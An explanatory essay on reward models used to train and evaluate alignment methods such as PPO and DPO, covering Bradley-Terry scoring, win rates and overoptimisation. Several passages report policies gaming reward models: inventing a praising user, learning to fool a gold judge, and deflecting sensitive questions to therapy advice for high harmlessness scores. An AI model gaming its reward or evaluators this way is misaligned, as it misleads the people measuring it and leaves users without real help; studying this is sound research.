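# Reward Models as Evaluators of Alignment Methods, and the Limits of Small Ones

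## Reward models and their two uses

A reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how well people would like that response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, or another AI system, has picked the better of two responses. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF uses the reward model's score in place of a reader's judgment because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to most requests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this by asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may like one poem more than the other, but no rule determines which is better.

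Developers mostly use reward models during training. A second language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the second model to raise its scores. The same reward model can also score responses from language models that have finished training, which is a cheap way to find out which training method worked best. How far to trust this second use depends on what the scores measure, and that depends on how people compare responses and how the reward model learns from those comparisons.

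### Collecting comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical procedure at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a chat model. At each turn they saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. In a separate task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences. Every remaining comparison counted equally, and there were no ties. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

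For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, labellers instead ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and that the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one training example.

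Human preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. A reward model therefore has to learn what raters tend to prefer, and the standard training objective treats each choice as probabilistic.

### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. Write r(A) for the score of response A to some prompt. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and a judge picks A over B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting each strength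 to exp(r) gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, and 1/(1 + 0.368) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss is

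loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Each training step changes the model's weights to lower the average loss. The loss changes with the gap between the two scores at a rate equal to the probability the model gave to the response the labeller rejected. This rate is 0.27 if the labeller chose A, in which case training widens the gap, and 0.73 if the labeller chose B, in which case training narrows it. So a pair changes the model very little if the model already orders it correctly and confidently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

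Bai and colleagues checked whether the resulting percentages are accurate by comparing the score gap on test pairs with how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the formula closely, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. These results hold for responses like those in the training data.

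*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists several limits of the formula that more data cannot remove. The formula cannot represent ties. It assumes that preferences are transitive. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it predicts that they will pick A over C 88% of the time, even if their actual choices differ. It also compresses every aspect of quality into one number, so the score of a safe but unhelpful response already includes some trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

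### What the number does and does not mean

Training does not determine where zero lies on the score scale. Adding 100 to both scores in the example, making them 101.2 and 100.2, leaves the gap at 1, the prediction at 73%, and the loss unchanged.

The constant added to a reward model's scores can differ from one prompt to the next without changing the preferences they imply. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), where x is the prompt and y the response. Equivalent functions imply exactly the same preference probabilities. Because the training data only compared answers to the same question, a score of 3 for an answer about cooking and 1 for an answer about tenancy law doesn't show that the cooking answer is better, and both could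 be poor.

Raw scores from two different reward models are not directly comparable. One model might score A and B at 1.2 and 0.2, and another at −4.0 and −5.0. Both prefer A by 1.0, so they agree completely, but comparing 1.2 with −4.0 would wrongly suggest that the second model rated A far lower. Comparing the gaps is safer because a gap is supposed to be the log odds of a rater's choice, but that works only if both models are well calibrated. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to rescale their reward models' outputs because the way they had made the training labels left the models miscalibrated.

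Researchers choose the zero point for a reward model's scores by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model's scores so that responses written by labellers averaged 0. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores of each of their reward models so that the language model's responses before optimisation averaged 0. Under either convention, a reader can interpret a score of 2 as 2 above a stated reference point.

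### Policies and the methods that train them

In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here, the policy is the language model that writes the responses. An alignment method is a procedure for making those responses fit people's preferences.

**KL divergence** measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. To estimate it, researchers sample responses from the trained policy, subtract each response's log probability under the starting policy from its log probability under the trained policy, and average the differences. The value is zero when the two policies behave identically.

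**Best-of-n** uses an explicit reward model and doesn't train the policy. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This selection still shifts the distribution of outputs. Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

**PPO**, or proximal policy optimisation, also needs an explicit reward model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes responses more likely if they scored higher than expected and less likely if they scored lower. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective that removes the incentive to change the policy too much in one update. In RLHF, developers usually also subtract a penalty from the score, proportional to the KL divergence between the current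 policy and the starting one, to keep the policy from drifting too far.

**DPO**, or direct preference optimisation, has no explicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal, a high score minus a KL penalty, and show that any policy that is optimal for it corresponds to the reward

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

where π is the policy, π_ref its starting point and β the weight of the penalty. The last term would be very expensive to compute, but it is exactly the kind of prompt-dependent constant that drops out of a score difference. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the policy trains on preference pairs directly, acting as its own implicit reward model. (A developer can still bring an explicit reward model in by the back door, by using it to label the pairs.)

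### Training signal and evaluator

A reward model can supply a training signal or evaluate finished policies. In training, its scores change the policy, as in PPO or when the reward model picks or labels data for another method. In evaluation, each policy answers a set of prompts and the reward model scores the answers, but nobody uses the scores to update the policies. The same reward model can serve both purposes.

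Bai and colleagues used reward models for both training and evaluation in one experiment. They split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, then trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. Work on image generation now also separates the training signal from the evaluators. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on data labelled by a program that reads the text in generated images, and uses several other scoring models, including HPSv3 and UniReward, only at test time. The reason for the separation is over-optimisation, in which training raises a reward model's score while quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a policy whose rating from its own reward model kept rising while a separate reference rating fell.

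It is easy to use a reward model for both purposes without noticing. The InstructGPT team trained a model on human demonstrations, then used reward-model scores on a validation set to choose the final version. The scores did not affect the model's training updates, but choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates is best-of-n applied to whole models, so the winner's score is partly a result of the selection. A reward model is held out only if it was not used to train or select the policies it scores.

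Three other tools are easily confused with reward models used as evaluators. One is the benchmark for reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, released RewardBench, whose core consists of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a point whenever it scores the better response higher, so guessing scores 50%. Because RewardBench tests reward models rather than policies, a good result does not by itself guarantee that a reward model will evaluate policies well.

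A large-model judge is a general language model with written instructions to compare or grade responses. It needs no special training on preferences, and it answers in words, typically with a short explanation followed by a verdict for one side or a tie. Judges often see both responses at once, whereas a standard reward model scores each response separately. A judge making pairwise decisions can therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on the same prompt, which a reward model can't do because its scores put all the responses in a single order. Judges also have their own biases, and the widely used prompt that Lambert reproduces includes instructions to ignore the length and order of the responses. Confusingly, many papers call such judges "generative reward models".

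Tasks with verifiable answers need neither tool. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, a program can compare the policy's final answer with it, and developers now run reinforcement learning on such checks as a separate training stage. These checks only work on tasks where correctness is defined, so reward models matter most for requests like the goldfish poem, which has no correct answer.

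Researchers in fields such as machine translation used evaluation metrics to score generated text automatically long before RLHF. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job as these metrics, because both take in generated text and output a score meant to match human judgement. Yet researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other's work, which made up fewer than 10% of the papers cited in his analysis.

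He also shows that the separation has a drawback. He tried CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard translation questions of a multilingual reward-model benchmark, whose developers had not included it. The task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. For translations from English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, and for those into German it came within a point of the best large model. For translations into English it did much worse than GPT-4o, at 59% against 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. The results are mixed but striking for such a small model, and they suggest that a specialised scorer can make up for a large difference in size on the task it was built for.

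Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but stay distinct, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. He does not conclude that reward models and metrics can replace each other. In his view, their resemblance is a reason for developers to choose more carefully which one to train against and which one to use to evaluate the result.

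## How a fixed reward model compares alignment methods

To compare PPO with DPO, a research group can train one policy with each method, have both policies answer the same prompts, and score the answers with a reward model whose weights stay fixed. The method whose policy scores higher wins, but choices made at each step can change the result.

### The procedure

The policies should start from the same model and learn from the same preference data, so that a difference in scores reflects the method. Matching the data takes some care because DPO trains directly on preference pairs, whereas PPO needs a reward model and prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) started both methods from Tülu 2, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. Each preference dataset was used to train a policy with DPO and to supply both the reward model's training data and the prompts for PPO.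 PPO also learned from responses it generated during training, but both methods used the same number of preference labels. The paper compared the policies on 11 benchmarks instead of with a reward model, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. The dataset mattered much more. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across datasets, so comparing policies trained on different data would show very little about the methods.

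Next, the researchers fix a set of prompts that none of the policies trained on. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained policies to be both helpful and harmless, combined prompts written for 14 safety categories, held-out prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful responses. The prompts should also resemble those the reward model trained on. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used reward models to score answers to one set of safety prompts but not another, because the second set might have differed too much from the reward models' training data for accurate scores.

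Each policy then answers every prompt with the same sampling settings. The main setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the policy picks each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), it always picks the most probable token. *AlignTune* (2026), a training toolkit, uses greedy decoding in evaluation to reduce random variation. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DPO, uses a temperature of 0.7 for every method. At that temperature, a policy can answer the same prompt differently each time, so averaging the scores of several responses gives a steadier result.

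The reward model scores each response separately. Six policies answering 500 prompts produce 3,000 responses, and once these are scored, any two policies can be compared by subtracting their scores. A judge that looks at two responses at a time would need 7,500 comparisons to cover all 15 pairs of policies on the 500 prompts, or 15,000 if it sees each pair of responses in both orders. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) used two open reward models to score the responses to 1,000 held-out prompts once, then reused the scores in every comparison.

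The subtraction should go prompt by prompt. For prompt x, with response a from policy A and response b from policy B, the difference is

d = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that any prompt-dependent constant in the scores cancels in d. It also cancels in the difference between two policies' average scores, but only if both averages cover the same prompts. If a researcher drops one policy's failed response but keeps the other policy's response to that prompt, the prompt's constant remains in the difference.

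Finally, the researcher reports a 95% interval for the average difference over n prompts. The interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the average, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. Another option is the bootstrap, which redraws the set of prompts at random thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting averages. Both methods account for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for the reward model's mistakes or chance in training the policies.

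### Mean reward difference and win rate

The differences between A's and B's scores can be summarised by their average, called the mean reward difference, or by the win rate. The win rate is the share of prompts on which A scores higher than B, usually with ties counted as half.

Win rate and mean score can favor different methods. Suppose that over five prompts, method A's score minus method B's is +0.2, +0.3, +0.1, +0.2 and −2.0. A wins four of the five prompts, a win rate of 80%, but the mean difference is −0.24, so B has the higher mean score.

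The win rate measures how often the reward model scores A's response higher. The mean measures how much higher or lower A scores on average, so one large gap can outweigh several small ones. If A gave a dangerous answer to the fifth prompt, the mean reflects how bad it was, while the win rate counts it as one loss among five. But if the reward model mis-scores a response because of odd formatting, that one error can decide the comparison of means.

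Collecting more prompts does not settle the disagreement between the mean and the win rate. With five prompts, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about −1.5 to +1.0, so either policy could be ahead. If the same pattern repeated over 500 prompts, the interval would shrink to between −0.32 and −0.16, and the win rate would lie between roughly 76% and 83%. The mean would then clearly favour one policy and the win rate the other.

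A useful compromise is to use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the five differences into predicted chances that a rater would pick A: 55%, 57%, 52%, 55% and 12%. Their average is 46%, which is below half because A won four prompts narrowly and lost one by a wide margin. This average limits the influence of any single prompt, but it makes sense only if the reward model's percentages are accurate.

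A mean score difference of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores usually vary. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* compares ways to choose training data for reward models, and it reports relative gains to address this problem. Each resulting reward model picks the best of eight responses, and the paper divides the new method's gain over a baseline by the baseline's gain over random picking. If random picks average 1.0, the baseline 3.0 and the new method 3.2, the improvement is 0.2/2.0, or 10%. Shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change this percentage.

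### How Meta used and checked reward scores

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used reward models to choose between versions of its chat model. The team produced five successive RLHF versions and tried several variants at each stage. To save money and time, it first compared the variants by how much they improved under its latest reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It later used human evaluation for the major versions only.

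To see how far they could trust the reward scores, the researchers had three annotators rate each answer in a test set on a 7-point scale. The scores tracked the ratings well for both helpfulness and safety, which the training did not guarantee, since the reward models had only learned to compare answers to the same prompt. But the test covered individual answers of widely varying quality, while a choice between two variants of one model may depend on small differences, and the reward models were much less reliable on those. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs in which they had called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those in which they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

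The team also worried that training against the reward models would make their scores drift away from human preferences, so it scored the policies with a second, more general reward model trained on a range of public preference datasets. Scores that kept rising only on the reward models used in training would have been a warning sign. The researchers saw no such divergence and suggested that their repeated rounds of model updates might be helping to prevent it.

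The comparison with ChatGPT shows why outside checks were still useful. On 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat ahead in both categories from the third RLHF version onwards. Meta's team suspected that these reward models were biased towards Llama 2-Chat, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge. The lead shrank, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. In a separate human evaluation with about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, so it was only slightly ahead. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Llama 2-Chat's advantage looked smaller as the evaluator became more independent of Meta's training.

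### Rankings in research papers

Researchers who propose new alignment methods often use reward models to rank them against older ones. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced *RRHF*, which samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them with a reward model, and trains the policy to make the higher-ranked ones more probable. They compared it with PPO, starting both from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used the same public reward model to train both policies and to score them, so the scores measured how well each method had maximised its target. Both averaged −1.03. Human raters also saw little difference, preferring RRHF in 27% of comparisons and PPO in 25%, with 48% ties. The researchers repeated the RRHF training three times and got −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. A variant with a different sampling method scored −0.96, but its lead of 0.07 is not much more than the spread of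 0.04 between identical runs.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, used one reward model for training and another for evaluation "to avoid unfairness". Their method, PRO, trains a policy on whole rankings of responses. With every method starting from LLaMA-7B and using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, PRO scored 55.35, DPO 52.75, RRHF 52.25 and conventional RLHF 48.93. When the researchers added a third response to each prompt, written by Alpaca, DPO moved slightly ahead of PRO, 59.27 to 58.72. When ChatGPT wrote the extra responses instead, PRO led again, 67.97 to 64.10. The results table gives no intervals, so it is hard to tell whether DPO's narrow lead is meaningful. The human evaluation does not help answer this, because it compared PRO with the dataset's preferred responses, not with DPO.

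Song and colleagues also passed each score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, to stop a few extreme scores from dominating the average. But the result then depends on the scores' arbitrary zero point. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 become 0.77 and 0.55, a gap of 0.22. If both scores were 5 points higher, the gap would shrink to about 0.003, even though they would still differ by 1 and so imply the same preference. Applying the sigmoid to the difference between two scores, as the Bradley-Terry formula does, avoids this problem.

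*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares methods using four evaluators. The paper's method, RSO, uses a reward model to select responses that resemble those of an ideal policy, labels pairs of them, and trains on the pairs. It can use the loss from DPO or from SLiC, whose loss stops pushing two responses apart once the gap is large enough. The evaluators were the reward model that had labelled the training pairs, a separate reward model built on a different language model but trained on the same preference data, a large-model judge, and a group of human raters. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. The first three columns give win rates against a reference summary, and the last shows how often raters picked each method when they saw summaries from the first three rows together.

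| Method | Training reward model | Separate reward model | Large-model judge | Human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 21% |
| DPO loss, pairs from the starting policy | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% | 10% |
| DPO loss, RSO pairs | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 48% |
| SLiC loss, original human pairs | 86.9% | 79.8% | 60.5% | not tested |
| SLiC loss, RSO pairs | 93.4% | 84.4% | 69.3% | not tested |

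All four evaluators rate RSO with DPO's loss above plain DPO, which is good evidence for the main claim. They disagree on many of the other comparisons. The separate reward model scores SLiC's loss on the original pairs above DPO, while the large-model judge scores it 7 points below. All three automatic evaluators rank the second row above plain DPO, but human raters picked plain DPO twice as often.

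Evaluators can also agree on the winner but disagree about the size of its lead. *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared its method, VCB, with DPO, PPO and others, starting from a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A public reward model preferred VCB to DPO on 58.7% of dialogue prompts and 56.4% of summaries, leads of 17.4 and 12.8 points. The leads were 6.5 and 20.9 points when GPT-4 judged, and 7 and 17 when two human annotators did. VCB's lead was therefore larger in dialogue according to the reward model, but larger in summaries according to GPT-4 and the annotators. The reward model agreed with human labels on only 69.3% of dialogue pairs and 71.5% of summary pairs, and evaluators this weak were common in papers of the time.

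*Safe RLHF* evaluated its policies with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, both built for evaluation and not used to train any policy. The researchers trained the two models on data from all three rounds of the project. The cost model also learned from labels marking responses as safe or unsafe, so its zero point separates the two groups, whereas an ordinary reward model's zero point has no meaning. The researchers plotted every response by reward and cost and found that the first two rounds mainly reduced harm and the third mainly increased helpfulness. Human labels confirmed the overall change in safety, with harmful responses falling from 53.08% to 2.45%.

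Newer papers still use this kind of evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) compares a new method, HC-RLHF, with Safe RLHF, using reward and cost models that the researchers trained. On prompts where both policies gave safe responses, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF 70.21% of the time when the starting model was LLaMA3.2-3B and 92.2% of the time when it was Qwen2.5-3B. The 22-point gap between starting models of similar size suggests that neither win rate is a property of the method alone.

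*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DPPO with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several responses to each prompt against one another. Policies trained with each method used the same open 8-billion-parameter reward model, and DPPO reached higher scores faster. The DPPO policy then achieved a length-controlled win rate of 80.90% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a large-model judge. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses a stricter design to study how errors in a reward model affect the policies it trains. The researchers evaluated the policies with a reward model that had not trained any of them, and reported the increase in mean reward and the win rate on the same 500 prompts.

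### What to hold equal or report

**Length.** Training on preferences can make responses longer, and a reward model may favour long responses whatever their content. To counter this preference, the developers of the Beam language model subtracted a penalty for long answers during training (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *LSC-DPO* reports a length-adjusted win rate as its main result. Such adjustments help but can fail. Lambert writes in *RLHF roundup*, a 2024 Interconnects newsletter post, that the PPO models from Ivison and colleagues did well on a length-controlled benchmark but were still extremely wordy. At a minimum, researchers should publish each policy's average response length next to its score.

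Ivison and colleagues found that tuning β, the weight of the KL penalty, was important for PPO. If the PPO policy scores higher than the DPO policy but has twice the KL divergence from the reference model, the higher score may only mean that its β was lower. It is fairer to train each method at several values of β and compare scores at the same KL divergence.

The same sampling temperature can suit one policy better than another. Touvron and colleagues sampled many responses, kept the top one, and found that RLHF changed which temperature worked best. After RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 samples. Repeating a comparison at two or three temperatures shows whether the ranking depends on temperature.

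Song and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens, and Mao and colleagues limited them to 256 for dialogue and 72 for summaries. If a policy writes longer answers, a limit can cut them off mid-sentence, so it helps to report how many responses reached it. Responses can also run too long. Yuan and colleagues had to cut responses where a policy began writing the user's next message, because a policy could raise its score by inventing a user who praised the answer as harmless and helpful.

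**Checkpoint choice.** Developers save many versions of a policy, called checkpoints, during training. For each method, Liu and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest win rate under the training reward model. This treats the methods equally, but it inflates the win rates in the first column of the table, so the other evaluators give a cleaner comparison. The choice of checkpoint can also determine the ranking. In an early version of Beam's training, the policy's rating on a separate in-house test peaked early and then collapsed, so its rank would depend on when the developers stopped training.

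### Why researchers choose this evaluator

The main advantage of a fixed reward model is its low cost. *Safe RLHF* calls human evaluation the gold standard but says that relying on it alone takes too much time and money. Reward models are also cheaper than large-model judges because, as Lambert explains, a reward model scores a text with one prediction, while a judge generates many tokens to reach a verdict. He suggested that replacing judges with reward models could make many evaluations orders of magnitude cheaper. This makes it practical to score every checkpoint of every method, which few groups could afford to do with human evaluators.

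Reward models also give finer-grained results than human raters. The raters judged 48% of comparisons between RRHF and PPO to be ties, and 56% of those between PRO and the dataset's responses. A reward model gives a numerical difference for each such pair, and over many prompts small differences can add up to a measurable one, though they may not reflect anything people care about.

The last reason is repeatability. A reward model with fixed weights gives the same response the same score every time, apart from small numerical variations. Other evaluators can be less consistent. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) has a table where method A's win rate against method B and B's against A do not add up to 100%, because the researchers ran two independent judgments for each pair.

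Commercial judges can also become unavailable. *LSC-DPO* re-evaluated several published policies on the Arena-Hard benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, because the original judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was no longer accessible. Every policy trained on preferences scored below the model it had started from, which did not happen on two other benchmarks. Without the original judge, it was impossible to check how much of this came from the change of judge. Anyone who has kept a copy of an open reward model can rerun an old comparison with it, or add a new method to the ranking years later.

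## Why the evaluator should not be the training signal

A policy's score from the reward model used to train it usually overstates how much the policy has improved. Training raises the score partly by finding responses that the reward model rates too highly. The overstatement depends on how a method uses the reward model and how strongly it optimizes the score, so ranking methods by this score can put a worse one ahead of a better one, even when they share the same prompts, data and sampling settings.

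This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle behind Gehrmann's warning about measures that become targets. The law alone doesn't prove that a separate evaluator is worth the trouble, because the effect could be too small to matter, or it could be the same for every method and leave their ranking unchanged.

Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on pairs of responses from three stages of their project. It agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of the pairs from the earliest models, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from RLHF policies. Accuracy was lowest on the best responses, which are the kind that training produces. The reward models also scored a confident answer about how US presidential elections work, which gave the wrong number of electors, much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

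### How selection inflates a score

The simplest kind of mistake is random noise. Let X be a response's true quality, and suppose the reward model's score is X + Z, where Z is noise unrelated to X. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response with score c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, because X and Z have the same distribution and each contributes half of the total on average. A response that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1. If the noise had a third of the variance of quality, the expected quality would be 1.5.

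Equal variance may sound pessimistic, but it isn't far from real reward models. With that much noise, a reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, close to the 74% above. (The comparison is rough, because crowdworkers make mistakes too, so agreement with them understates a reward model's accuracy.)

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's quality and independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a policy returns the highest-scoring of 16 responses. The winners have an average score of about 2.5 but an average quality of about 1.25. A second reward model, with equally large but unrelated noise, would give the same winners an average score of about 1.25. It is no more accurate on any single response, but its average is right because the policy didn't select responses for its errors, so they cancel out over many prompts. Real reward models share some of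 their errors, so a second model would correct only part of the overestimate.

The inflation matters most when only one of two methods has used the reward model. Suppose method A trains against it and improves the policy by 1, while method B learns from human labels and improves the policy by 1.5. The reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1.5, so A appears better even though B is. The second reward model would score them correctly, at 1 and 1.5.

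If both methods optimise the same reward model and random noise is the only problem, the ranking is still correct, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. The reward model only exaggerates the gap between the methods. A researcher comparing two settings of one algorithm might reasonably accept that. Gao and colleagues tested real reward models and found that noise was only part of the problem.

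### When the score rises and quality falls

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside 10% of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

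The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the researchers found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early improvement, and β determines how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the PPO curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

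With α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the gold gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. With about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gold gain falls to 0.75. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so it might rise from 2 to 3. An evaluator that relied on the proxy would then score the second policy 50% higher than the first, although its gold gain is 25% lower.

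One of the paper's examples of this uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy picks "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picks a description of a tornado, and the proxy score rises to 0.90 while the gold score drops to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picks an answer about potholes that the gold model rates slightly above the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

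Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the proxy misjudging responses unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may have learned to reward length without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers that are far too long. Random noise can't explain the fall, because under the noise formula a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, noise lowers α, and failures on unfamiliar responses produce β.

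Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For PPO, a single α fitted every size, but β shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

More training data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A model that guesses has a loss of 0.693, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686. Repeating those comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to do clearly better than chance, but the researchers note that some of their other internal results contradict this.

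Policy size mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiments covered only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger policies.

PPO and best-of-n inflated the proxy score by different amounts, which is the most important finding for comparing alignment methods. Early on, PPO needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a ranking by proxy score would have unfairly favoured PPO. Later the bias reversed, and PPO's peak gold score was higher than best-of-n's. No fixed correction to the proxy score would work, because the right correction depends on both the method and the stage of training.

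The main weakness of these experiments is that the gold reward model is not a person, so they measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. The pattern has reappeared in newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate it. Policies trained against small judges that scored without reasoning first earned rising scores from those judges but falling scores from the gold judge. Policies trained against small judges that did reason earned high scores from the gold judge, but largely because they had learned to fool it as well.

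### Evidence from human preferences and from rubrics

Bai and colleagues tested for the same effect with reward models trained on human choices. They split their preference data in half, using one half for the reward models that trained the policy and the other for held-out reward models. With the largest reward models (52 billion parameters), the two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores than the held-out one. The researchers conclude that the policy had started to exploit errors specific to the first half of the data. They add that the test could miss errors common to both halves, so the gap may understate the problem.

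Crowdworkers preferred the policies more as training went on, but the size of the improvement did not match the reward model's predictions. Some early policies urged users to seek therapy or professional help in response to any remotely sensitive question, yet received harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the training data.

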